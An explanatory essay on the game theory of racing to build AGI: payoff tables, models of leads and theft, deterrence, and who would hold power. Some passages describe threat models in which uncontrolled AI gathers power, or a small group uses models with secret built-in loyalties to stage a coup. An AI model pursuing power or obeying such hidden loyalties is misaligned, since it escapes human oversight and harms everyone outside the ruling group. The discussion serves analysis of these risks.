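# Why self-interested actors may race to build transformative AI, and how ignored risks lead to catastrophe

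## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The AI race argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. According to this argument, companies and states that care only about themselves can have good reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) too fast and with too little care, even when they know that it could destroy them along with everyone else. Whoever finishes first might gain permanent power over the rest of the world. A developer that slows down to make its system safe gives its rivals a better chance of gaining that power, and much of the harm that haste may cause would fall on people whose losses the developer does not count. In public debate, some writers use this reasoning to explain why the race is dangerous, while others use it to explain why their own side must win.

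AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions differ. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, requires AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The choice of definition makes little difference to the argument, because any AI strong enough to let its owner dominate all rivals could be the goal of a race. For the same reason, some of the literature is about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything.

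Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A technology can have such effects without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spread gradually from economy to economy, as the inventions of the industrial revolution did.

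A race here means a situation in which each developer goes faster or takes less care because others might build transformative AI first. A company that rushes only because its customers are impatient is not in a race, since it would rush just as much without competitors.

Catastrophe covers several outcomes. People may lose control of an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs, and such a system would have reason to gather power, because power helps achieve almost any goal. AI may also lead to mass killing by people, if someone uses it as a weapon or if a state attacks a rival that is close to AGI. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear power might risk such an attack if it believed the rival's AI would soon take away its ability to retaliate. Finally, the winner of the race may use AGI to make its rule permanent, which is usually called lock-in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe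 as at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight.

The argument is about self-interested actors, meaning people, firms or states that count only their own gains and losses, including their own destruction. Such an actor has reason to fear losing control of its AI, but it also has reason to want permanent rule, which is a disaster for everyone except the ruler.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

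Game theorists use a number, called a payoff, to represent how good an outcome is for a player. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. It need not be a good outcome for any player.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to show how advocates of racing see the situation, but they reject this view. In each cell, the first number is Developer 1's payoff and the second is Developer 2's.

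| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Developer 2 holds back, Developer 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Developer 1 therefore does better by racing whatever Developer 2 does, and the same is true for Developer 2. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium.

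The payoff for racing alone might be 2.5 instead of 4, because a rushed AGI could escape its developer's control or because winning is worth less than its advocates think. With the other payoffs unchanged, Developer 1 now does better to hold back if Developer 2 holds back, since 3 beats 2.5, but it should still race if Developer 2 races, since 2 beats 0. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both developers prefer mutual restraint. This is called a trust game, stag hunt or assurance game.

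Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for cutting the payoff for racing alone from 4 only to 3, which makes it equal to the payoff for joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman hold that the contest between states is a trust game. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, denies that going fast is clearly good "even selfishly".

The RAND report reduces the dispute to one inequality. Two identical countries compete. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one accelerates alone, its careful rival still wins with some probability x, which is below one half, so the accelerating country raises its own chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its expected gain from doing so is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Against this stands c, the cost of the extra danger,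 which both countries bear as soon as either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust game if c is the larger side. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone then gains 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and any danger that costs a country more than that makes mutual restraint stable. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), makes the same comparison with the odds of disaster in place of a fixed cost: if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game turns into a trust game once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent.

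In the RAND model, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full danger, so the other cannot reduce it by holding back. The result is different when the danger falls on whoever takes the risk, as in the two-company game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where a company that works unsafely risks losing everything. If each company can only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual unsafe work is the only equilibrium when that risk is below about 0.515. Between 0.515 and 0.921, mutual safety is also an equilibrium, as in a trust game. Above 0.921, mutual safety is the only equilibrium, because working unsafely is then a bad gamble even against an unsafe competitor.

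The two main games require different kinds of agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by cheating even when it is certain that the other will comply, so a treaty needs penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs. In a trust game, a party has no wish to cheat if it is sure the other will comply, so a treaty needs to provide that assurance, which inspection can do without changing the payoffs.

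How confident a developer must be that the other will hold back depends on the payoffs. In the altered table above, let q be the probability that the other developer holds back. The expected payoff is 3q for holding back and 2.5q + 2(1 − q) for racing, so restraint is better only if q is above 0.8. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative trust game has payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back while the other races. Restraint is better there if q is above 1/9. Both tables describe trust games, but a modest suspicion of the other developer is enough to start a race in the first, while the second requires near certainty that the other will race. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to put little weight on anything in their table beyond the order of the numbers.

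### The argument in five premises

The argument for a race among self-interested actors has five premises.

1. The first actor to build AGI gains lasting control over the others.
2. Taking less care makes an actor faster.
3. Each actor counts only its own gains and losses.
4. Rivals will go ahead whatever any one actor does.
5. No binding agreement is available.

These assumptions imply that all the actors will rush, and that the chance of disaster will be higher than any of them would choose if they could decide together.

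Premise 1 describes the prize for winning the race. It combines a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, with lock-in, which makes that dominance permanent. Critics doubt that a lead in AI would last long enough to give anyone such dominance. If they are wrong, coming second may be nearly as bad as disaster, and an actor will give up a great deal to avoid it.

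Premise 2 is that caution slows development. In an example from Shulman and Armstrong (2011), more computing power lets AI systems work too fast for humans to follow, which greatly accelerates progress but rules out detailed supervision. A developer that insists on supervision has to give up some of that speed. If precautions took no time, rivals could compete as hard as they liked and still be safe.

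Under premise 3, the actor weighs what it would give up by holding back against the chance that it will itself perish, and leaves out the deaths of others. Premise 4 removes another reason for restraint, because an actor who expects someone else to run the risk anyway cannot remove the danger by stopping and can only change who wins.

Premise 5 rules out the remaining way to avoid a race. Shulman and Armstrong compared AI with nuclear weapons and found that an AI treaty would be harder to police, because AI research requires skilled people and computers, whereas a bomb requires rare radioactive material. Violations would also be harder to punish. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can still be sanctioned the following year, but one that secretly develops very advanced AI may by then be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

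The premises play different roles in the argument. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that two conditions are enough to make a game's only equilibrium worse for everyone than joint restraint: each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, and everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Premises 1 to 3 are meant to show that AI development meets those conditions. The difficulty of enforcement, which Dasdan lists separately, explains why the players do not simply agree to cooperate.

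None of this requires malice or stupidity. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that is close to superintelligence and believes that building it carries a 10 percent risk of an uncontrolled system that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers subjection to China as bad as extinction. A state that cares above all about its own survival would then go ahead, knowingly accepting a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome to avoid a 20 percent chance. Someone choosing for humanity as a whole might well stop, because people who live under a foreign power are still alive. The 20 percent is also held fixed in this calculation, though American restraint could make Chinese restraint more likely, and an American rush could make it less likely.

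Belief in premises 1 and 4 can lead to a race even if the premises are false, because actors decide based on what they believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point in its own model of two rival states. Two governments will race towards a prize that may not exist if each is convinced that AGI will bring lasting control and that the other is pursuing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, an actor races even if it expects its rival to hold back, so premise 4 only predicts what the rival, facing the same payoffs, will do. In a trust game, whether an actor races depends entirely on whether it believes premise 4. The race is then preemptive, because each side acts early only to stop the other from acting first. Abraham and colleagues found in every version of their model that a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

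Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing could also become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a state that starts to race out of suspicion gives its rival grounds for the same suspicion. An actor that holds both beliefs may still stay out of the race if it thinks the danger to itself is extreme, as in the upper range of the two-company game. Otherwise, the two beliefs are enough to start a race.

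### Where the argument came from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, gave the argument its first full mathematical treatment. It modelled teams that can finish sooner by skimping on safety, and suggested that such teams might cut their precautions a little at a time, each in response to the others, until none gained by cutting further. The philosopher David Chalmers had already discussed the idea by 2010 with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent dangerous AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Shulman and Armstrong set out most of the premises in 2011: a winner-take-all prize, gains for a few set against a danger to all humanity, and treaties that are hard to verify. Tomasik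 (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quoted Chalmers's account and stated premise 1 in its simplest form, that "whoever builds the first AI can take over the world". On the forum where the essay first appeared, James Miller replied with a passage from his book *Singularity Rising*, in which rival nations see the danger and desperately want an agreement, but fail to reach one because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Economists have since connected the argument to their work on patent races, where firms compete to be first with an invention; *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on a line of such models that goes back to 1979. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead examines when profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without any government making them do so.

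## What the first to build AGI would gain

A developer with the best AI might earn much more than its competitors, gain enough power to force its will on them, or secure that power so firmly that nobody could ever take it back. Under premise 1, the first to build AGI would gain the last and largest of these, lasting control.

The easiest gain to establish is commercial. AGI could replace employees, and the essay Keep the Future Human points out that employers will pay far more for a replacement than for a tool that makes their staff more productive. Labour costs are a substantial part of a world economy of about 100 trillion dollars a year, so even a fraction of them would bring AI companies trillions. Firms can compete hard for that money without threatening anyone's independence, and the company that comes second can still sell a good product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count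 such competition as an AGI race. They argue that a race needs a finishing line, and that nobody speaks of a race to the highest GDP. If AGI brings only wealth, the losers may eventually catch up, and the winner cannot dominate all of them together.

Governments also talk about economic and scientific leadership, but according to the same essay, military and intelligence leaders further fear that the first country with AGI could gain an advantage no other country could overcome. This is the decisive strategic advantage of premise 1, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as one large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the chapter in which he asks whether a single AI project could gain one. Whether an advantage is decisive always depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*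 notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy.

The early atomic age shows how hard it is to tell whether anyone has such an advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Readers who discussed Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. One thought an immediate attack on Soviet cities might have succeeded. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. A third doubted that any government would have accepted a gamble with equal chances of supremacy and destruction.

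If an actor used such an advantage to take over, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and people could create one by agreement without anyone winning a race. It need not mean lock-in, because a world republic could later vote to dissolve itself.

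### How a small lead could become domination

In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that size has rarely let anyone conquer the world. AI might be different because it can do AI research. A developer with better AI could improve its AI faster, and the improved AI would speed up the research further.

In a simple model of how this feedback could affect a six-month lead, a developer's capability after t months is 1/(T − t), where T is 24 for the leader and 30 for the follower. The leader's capability doubles in the first 12 months, again in the next 6 and again in the next 3, because each improvement shortens the wait for the next. The follower reaches each level six months after the leader. The table shows the ratio of their capabilities in this model and under two other kinds of growth, in which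 the leader also starts six months ahead and 1.25 times as capable.

| Month | Growth that speeds itself up | Exponential growth | Equal gains every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 23 | 7 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 23.9 | 61 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Under exponential growth, both developers improve by the same percentage each month, so the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. If they improve by the same amount each month, the leader's relative advantage slowly shrinks. A modest lead becomes enormous only if the percentage rate of improvement keeps rising, and even then it happens very late. At month 18, the leader is still only twice as capable. It is therefore hard to judge how much power a lead of a given number of months confers without knowing how fast AI is improving and whether that pace is rising.

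The formula gives infinite capability at month 24, which is impossible. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow the leader at some point. If the leader's progress stops at month 23, the follower has one seventh of its capability at that point, a quarter by month 26, and all of it by month 29. The leader therefore has six months to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

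Cyberattacks are probably the quickest way to do that, because they need no new factories. A leader could try to disable a rival's AI project or its military communications. Conventional military superiority would take longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and even if AI could design better ones in an afternoon, factories would still need time to build them, unless AI also made robotics advance much faster.

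Economic growth looks like the slowest route, at least for a company. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply included in Grace's summary, argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells it to the rest of the world, and that bigger groups overtake it if it does not. By his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spends 100 billion dollars would still need a hundredfold jump. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano thought it more likely that a state would seize such a company's wealth by force. He accepted that a very fast rise in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

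The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest to three lengths of time. They imagine two AGI systems, one of which begins its development later than the other by a lag L. Once mature, the leading system needs time A to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower its rival. The other system, once mature, needs time D to prepare a defence. If both take equally long to mature, that period cancels out, and the leader wins if

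A < L + D.

If the lag is four months and the defence takes one month, any attack that takes less than five months succeeds. An attack that takes 30 days comes too late if the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 10. The two philosophers also consider someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. On the probabilities they assign to that view, the leader has at least a 0.92 chance of prevailing.

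Two of the model's assumptions favour the leader: every attack on an undefended rival succeeds, and the follower cannot start on a defence until its own AGI has matured. Real rivals can start earlier by securing their computers with the AI they have, and a state with nuclear submarines already has a defence against conquest. The inequality is most convincing for purely digital attacks on rivals that have made no preparations. It also applies to AI systems that act on their own, so A would be longer for a leader who has to persuade a cabinet or a board before attacking.

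### How long rivals would stay behind

Advocates of racing tend to assume that some level of AI gives its owner power over everyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the gap may have to be much wider. If progress is fairly continuous, an actor with AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. To win, an actor would then have to get far ahead and stay there, while its rivals have several ways to catch up.

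It is often cheaper to follow the leading AI developer than to be the leader. At the frontier, additional computing power and data bring ever smaller improvements, and a follower can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. It can also steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt that a few months of work would get the companies to level four. A thief would still need the computers to run the model and the skill to improve it.

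Theft may shrink a lead without ending it. Suppose that in the example above, the follower steals the leader's model at month 22, but gets a version that is two months old. If the follower then improves at the same accelerating pace, it is two months behind instead of six. The leader is then 3 times as capable at month 23, instead of 7 times, and 21 times as capable at month 23.9. A two-month-old copy would be almost as good as the original if progress were slow, but in an explosion the thief would have to steal repeatedly to stay close, and the leader could use its AI to find and fix the holes in its own security.

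Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, roughly show how fast capability spreads without theft. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

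The gap is wider in the skills that matter most for domination. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and other cyber skills, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

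All these figures compare released models. They show that no developer can count on staying far ahead with a product it sells, as long as others keep giving away models that are only a few months behind. They leave open how far a company or a government could get with a model it kept to itself, and a developer bent on domination would have good reason to keep its model private.

The evidence on acceleration supports premise 1 more strongly. In late 2026 the evaluation group METR sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.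 METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

If only one developer doubled its pace, its lead would grow quickly. If it started four months ahead and made two years of progress in the next year while its rival made one, it would end the year 16 months ahead at the rival's pace. But METR's figures do not establish that Anthropic's lead is growing this way. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. With models from all developers included, Bot Mutiny reports, the figure was 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

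A doubled growth rate is also not enough to tell which kind of growth is under way. In the self-accelerating example, the leader's monthly growth rate has doubled by month 12, when the leader is only 1.5 times as capable as its follower. But a single improvement in research methods could double the rate too, after which it would stay constant. Observers would have to see the rate keep rising as the AI improves to tell the two apart.

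Much of the evidence that might help is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it has knowledge that its competitors lack and that is worth protecting. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a section written in August, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

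### How rivals could resist a leader

A state that is far behind in AI can still destroy its enemies if it has nuclear weapons. These protect it as long as some would survive a first strike, so the leader in AI could dominate it only by removing its ability to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help do this. It could analyse intelligence well enough to find missiles and submarines that now rely on staying hidden. Fast autonomous weapons could attack a state's nuclear weapons or the systems its government uses to command them.

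The leader would have to be very sure that a surprise attack on a rival's nuclear weapons would work, and it could not rehearse one. If the rival has 200 warheads that could reach the leader's cities and the attack destroys 99 percent of them, two are left. Even a self-interested leader would want to avoid losing those cities. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a serious obstacle to domination, even by a country with much better AI. However, it doesn't protect the many countries without nuclear weapons, or a company whose competitor is about to outgrow it. Deterrence might also fail gradually, because an actor could take over a rival's economy, networks and public debate without ever giving it a clear reason to use its weapons.

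Rivals might also attack the leader's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that the major powers should rely on this threat, and called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any state that tried to build superintelligence could expect covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and finally strikes on its data centres. Since each state would know this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that superintelligence could bring domination, and argue that rivals would therefore never let anyone build it.

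Sabotage works best against a large project that rivals can see and reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI also progresses through better algorithms and chips, which bombing cannot undo. As algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites, a leader would depend less on any one data centre. A large project could also use its own AI to find and fix the weaknesses that saboteurs exploit. If the project became too secure for covert sabotage and cyberattack, its rivals could only threaten to bomb it, and a state might then bomb an ordinary data centre by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence might slow AI development for some years but would not hold it back permanently.

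For the threat to work, the leader must also believe that its rivals see its project as a mortal danger and will act on that view. If it thinks they are bluffing, or that they do not know how far it has got, it will carry on. Rivals could underestimate its progress in the self-accelerating example, where a rival that looked at month 18 would find the leader only twice as capable and would have less than six months to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. The prospect of sabotage may even persuade a leader to hide its progress and finish as soon as possible.

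### Who would hold the power, and what would make it last

Saying that a country or a company would win the race doesn't specify who would give the AI its orders. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it, and he expected powerful states to monitor such projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. A company's property, staff and data centres are on some state's territory, within reach of its police. The company could hold world power only if it became stronger than its own government before the government reacted. A company that sold its AI to everyone would not hold such power, even if its systems did most of the world's work, because the copies would serve thousands of customers with conflicting aims.

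Within a government or a company, the power gained from AGI could go to a handful of people or a single leader. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many helpers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay or leak, and engineers can quit. AGI could do much of their work, and AI that obeyed one person would follow even illegal orders. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would use such systems in place of the human supporters it could not win over. A head of state might openly demand AI that is loyal to the office. An executive or engineer who controls training might build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few people might have access to far better AI than anyone else and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

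For some time, the plotters would still need people to guard buildings, repair machines and arrest opponents, because software alone cannot do these jobs. A coup without human helpers would require many capable robots or autonomous weapons, so slow progress in robotics could delay one. Institutions could also make such a coup harder by having several independent parties inspect how a model was trained, giving opposing branches of government equally good AI, and requiring AI systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone. A race works against these precautions because inspections take time and secrecy keeps inspectors out.

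AI that removes a ruler's need for supporters could also make the ruler's power last. Dictators depend on people who may turn against them, and when a dictator dies, the successor often changes course. AI systems do not age, and a ruler could copy them, store them in many places and have each check the others for any departure from the original instructions. They might then enforce the same orders long after the ruler's death. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might also use surveillance, reliable lie detection and even mind control to stop any internal opposition from forming, and thinks it could then be stable forever.

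Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would also have no other countries to correct it. Today, a badly governed country may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, pick up ideas from abroad or suffer an invasion. Even the largest empires of the past were exposed to such pressures, unlike a locked-in singleton. Bostrom does not treat a singleton as certain, since wider use of cryptography, for instance, might make it harder to govern the world from one centre.

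Permanence requires the AI to remain obedient, and this may be the weakest point in premise 1. Keep the Future Human argues that racing governments and companies take for granted that whoever builds AGI can control it, but that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more narrowly that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it still controls its AI, and that the self-accelerating progress that could create a huge lead also makes a loss of control more likely. In the example above, the leader's capability rises tenfold between month 23 and month 23.9, so its staff would have less than four weeks to check that each new system still did what they wanted.

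The first to build AGI would still be in danger after winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that an obedient first AGI does not guarantee obedient successors, so a winner that kept building stronger systems would risk losing control each time. It might have to leave much of its new power unused to avoid a disaster that would destroy it too. Someone who took power through a coup would be especially exposed, because they would have replaced human supporters with AI and few people would be left who could check the AI or switch it off.

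To gain lasting control, then, the first builder of AGI must get far enough ahead, use its lead before rivals can respond, keep its AI obedient, and hold on to its position. If each step has an even chance of success, provided the earlier ones succeed, the builder would gain lasting control about 6 percent of the time. If each step has a 90 percent chance, that rises to about 66 percent. Nobody has measured any of these chances, so two well-informed governments could look at the same evidence and reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Even a 6 percent chance might be enough to start a race, depending on how much an actor values lasting control and what it thinks it would lose by coming second.

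## What a self-interested actor counts and leaves out

The danger an actor will accept for a chance at lasting control depends on whose losses it counts. Under premise 3 it counts only its own, but these differ for a person, a firm and a state.

A self-interested person cares about their own life, health, wealth, power and standing, and about other people only as far as these affect them. Few people are that narrow. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an old person might gain from early AGI and still prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. A firm counts its profits and share value. The worst that can happen to it is bankruptcy, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

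A state counts its survival, its influence and, to varying degrees, the welfare of its citizens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. A state that cares about all its citizens is much less selfish than a person who cares only about themselves, but it still leaves out most of humanity. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if it counted every American death but no others, it would leave out about 96 percent of the deaths in a human extinction.

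The people who run a firm or a state also have interests of their own. A chief executive may lose a job and some shares if the company goes bankrupt, but would lose everything if humanity went extinct. A gamble can therefore be good for a company and bad for the person who decides to take it, or the reverse.

Some harms from AI fall entirely on others. If a company's AI puts people out of work or helps a criminal, the company loses nothing unless customers leave, victims sue or a government steps in. People not yet born cannot bring any of this about. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI firms keep the gains from frontier development but leave the cost of catastrophic risks out of their decisions about scaling and release. Different actors can ignore different harms. A government needs votes and taxes, so it cannot ignore job losses that a firm in its country can.

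Other harms, above all extinction, would also fall on the actor. Even a perfectly selfish person wants to avoid extinction, but counts only their own death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the figure of about $10 million at which US agencies value an average American life. At that value, the lives of everyone on Earth are worth about $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. For a 1 percent chance of extinction, a selfish person of average means would count an expected loss of $100,000, while the expected loss to everyone is about $800 trillion.

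### When rushing pays

Armstrong and colleagues use payoffs that can be used to calculate what a self-interested actor would do. The actor gets 1 if it wins the race safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The number e is how much the actor loses if a rival wins safely instead of it. If e is 0, the actor does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

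Let r be the chance of disaster and w the actor's chance of winning. If there is no disaster, the actor gets 1 with probability w and 1 − e otherwise, which averages 1 − e + ew. Rushing changes r from r0 to r1 and w from w0 to w1, and it pays if

(1 − r1)(1 − e + e·w1) > (1 − r0)(1 − e + e·w0).

Suppose that rushing raises an actor's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent and the chance of disaster from 5 to 30 percent. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of disaster the actor would accept for that improvement.

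| Loser's loss (e) | Payoff without rushing | Payoff from rushing | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.855 | 0.672 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.56 | 41% |

In this example, rushing benefits an actor only if its e is above about 0.75. An actor with an e of 1 knowingly makes its own destruction six times as likely, because rushing also cuts its chance of ending up under a rival from 47.5 to 14 percent. If the rival rushes for the same reason, each actor's chance of winning falls back to 0.5, while the danger remains at least 30 percent. Each then gets at most 0.35, down from 0.475 before either rushed.

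The formula treats the danger as the same whoever wins. A forum post from 2018, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, drops that assumption. Suppose a developer moves a few researchers from safety to speed. It gains because it is more likely to win, and it loses because its AGI, if it does win, is less likely to be safe. Let k be the rival's chance of building a safe AGI divided by the developer's own chance. The move pays if

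(relative fall in own safety) / (relative rise in chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e)k.

Suppose the move raises the developer's chance of winning by 2 percent, from 0.50 to 0.51, and lowers the chance that its AGI is safe by 1 percent, from 0.80 to 0.792. The left side is then 0.5. If the rival is equally careful, k is 1 and the right side equals e, so the move is worth making if e is above 0.5. Against a more careful rival, whose AGI would be safe with probability 0.96, e has to be above 0.58. Against a reckless rival, whose AGI would be safe with probability only 0.40, the move is worth making for a developer that cares even slightly who wins.

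Even an unselfish actor may therefore cut corners against a reckless rival, since the rival's victory would endanger everyone. One reader of the post worked out how far to go for a developer that doesn't care who wins, and whose chance of winning rises linearly as it cuts safety, reaching one half when it is as reckless as its rival. However reckless the rival is, this developer should cut safety only until its chance of winning reaches one quarter, and should cut nothing if its chance is already higher.

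Nobody can infer e from the behaviour of AI companies, because the fact that they are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. Grace compares them to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

### What makes second place costly

Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, but an actor can have a high e without any ill will. The value of e depends only on how the actor's loss from coming second compares with its loss from a disaster, both measured against winning. Suppose a company would be worth 5 trillion dollars if it won, 500 billion if it came second and nothing after a disaster. Coming second would cost it 4.5 of the 5 trillion, so e is 0.9, even if its managers like and admire their competitors. If second place meant bankruptcy, e would be 1, because the company's shares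 would be worth nothing whether or not the rest of the world survived.

Money alone rarely produces such a number for a person, because each extra dollar matters less than the one before. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) offers a way to measure this. An average American consumes about 40,000 dollars a year, and common estimates value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times as much. So on Jones's scale, where death counts as 0, the average American's life can be valued at 6. In one standard version of the model, each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 7.

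On that scale, even a life of unlimited wealth is worth only one sixth more than an ordinary American life. Someone who would be infinitely rich after winning and live like an average American after losing has an e of 0.14. An AI founder who would consume 1,000 times the average after losing and 100,000 times after winning has an e of about 0.0001. Jones also considers people who value every doubling of consumption equally, however rich they already are. The founder's e would then be 0.26, still far too low to make rushing worthwhile in the example above.

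Companies behave differently from individuals because a company's value to a large investor with many holdings keeps rising with every dollar of profit. A founder who would be content with a fraction of the profit may therefore run a company whose shareholders want more. The founder may also want money mostly for reasons other than what it can buy.

Power and rank are harder to share than wealth or long life. Two companies can both become rich, and two people can both live for centuries, but only one government can rule the world. A ruler who wants to be the most powerful person in the world would get little satisfaction from coming second, even if it brought prosperity. The same goes for people who care about status, since anything that raises one person's rank lowers someone else's.

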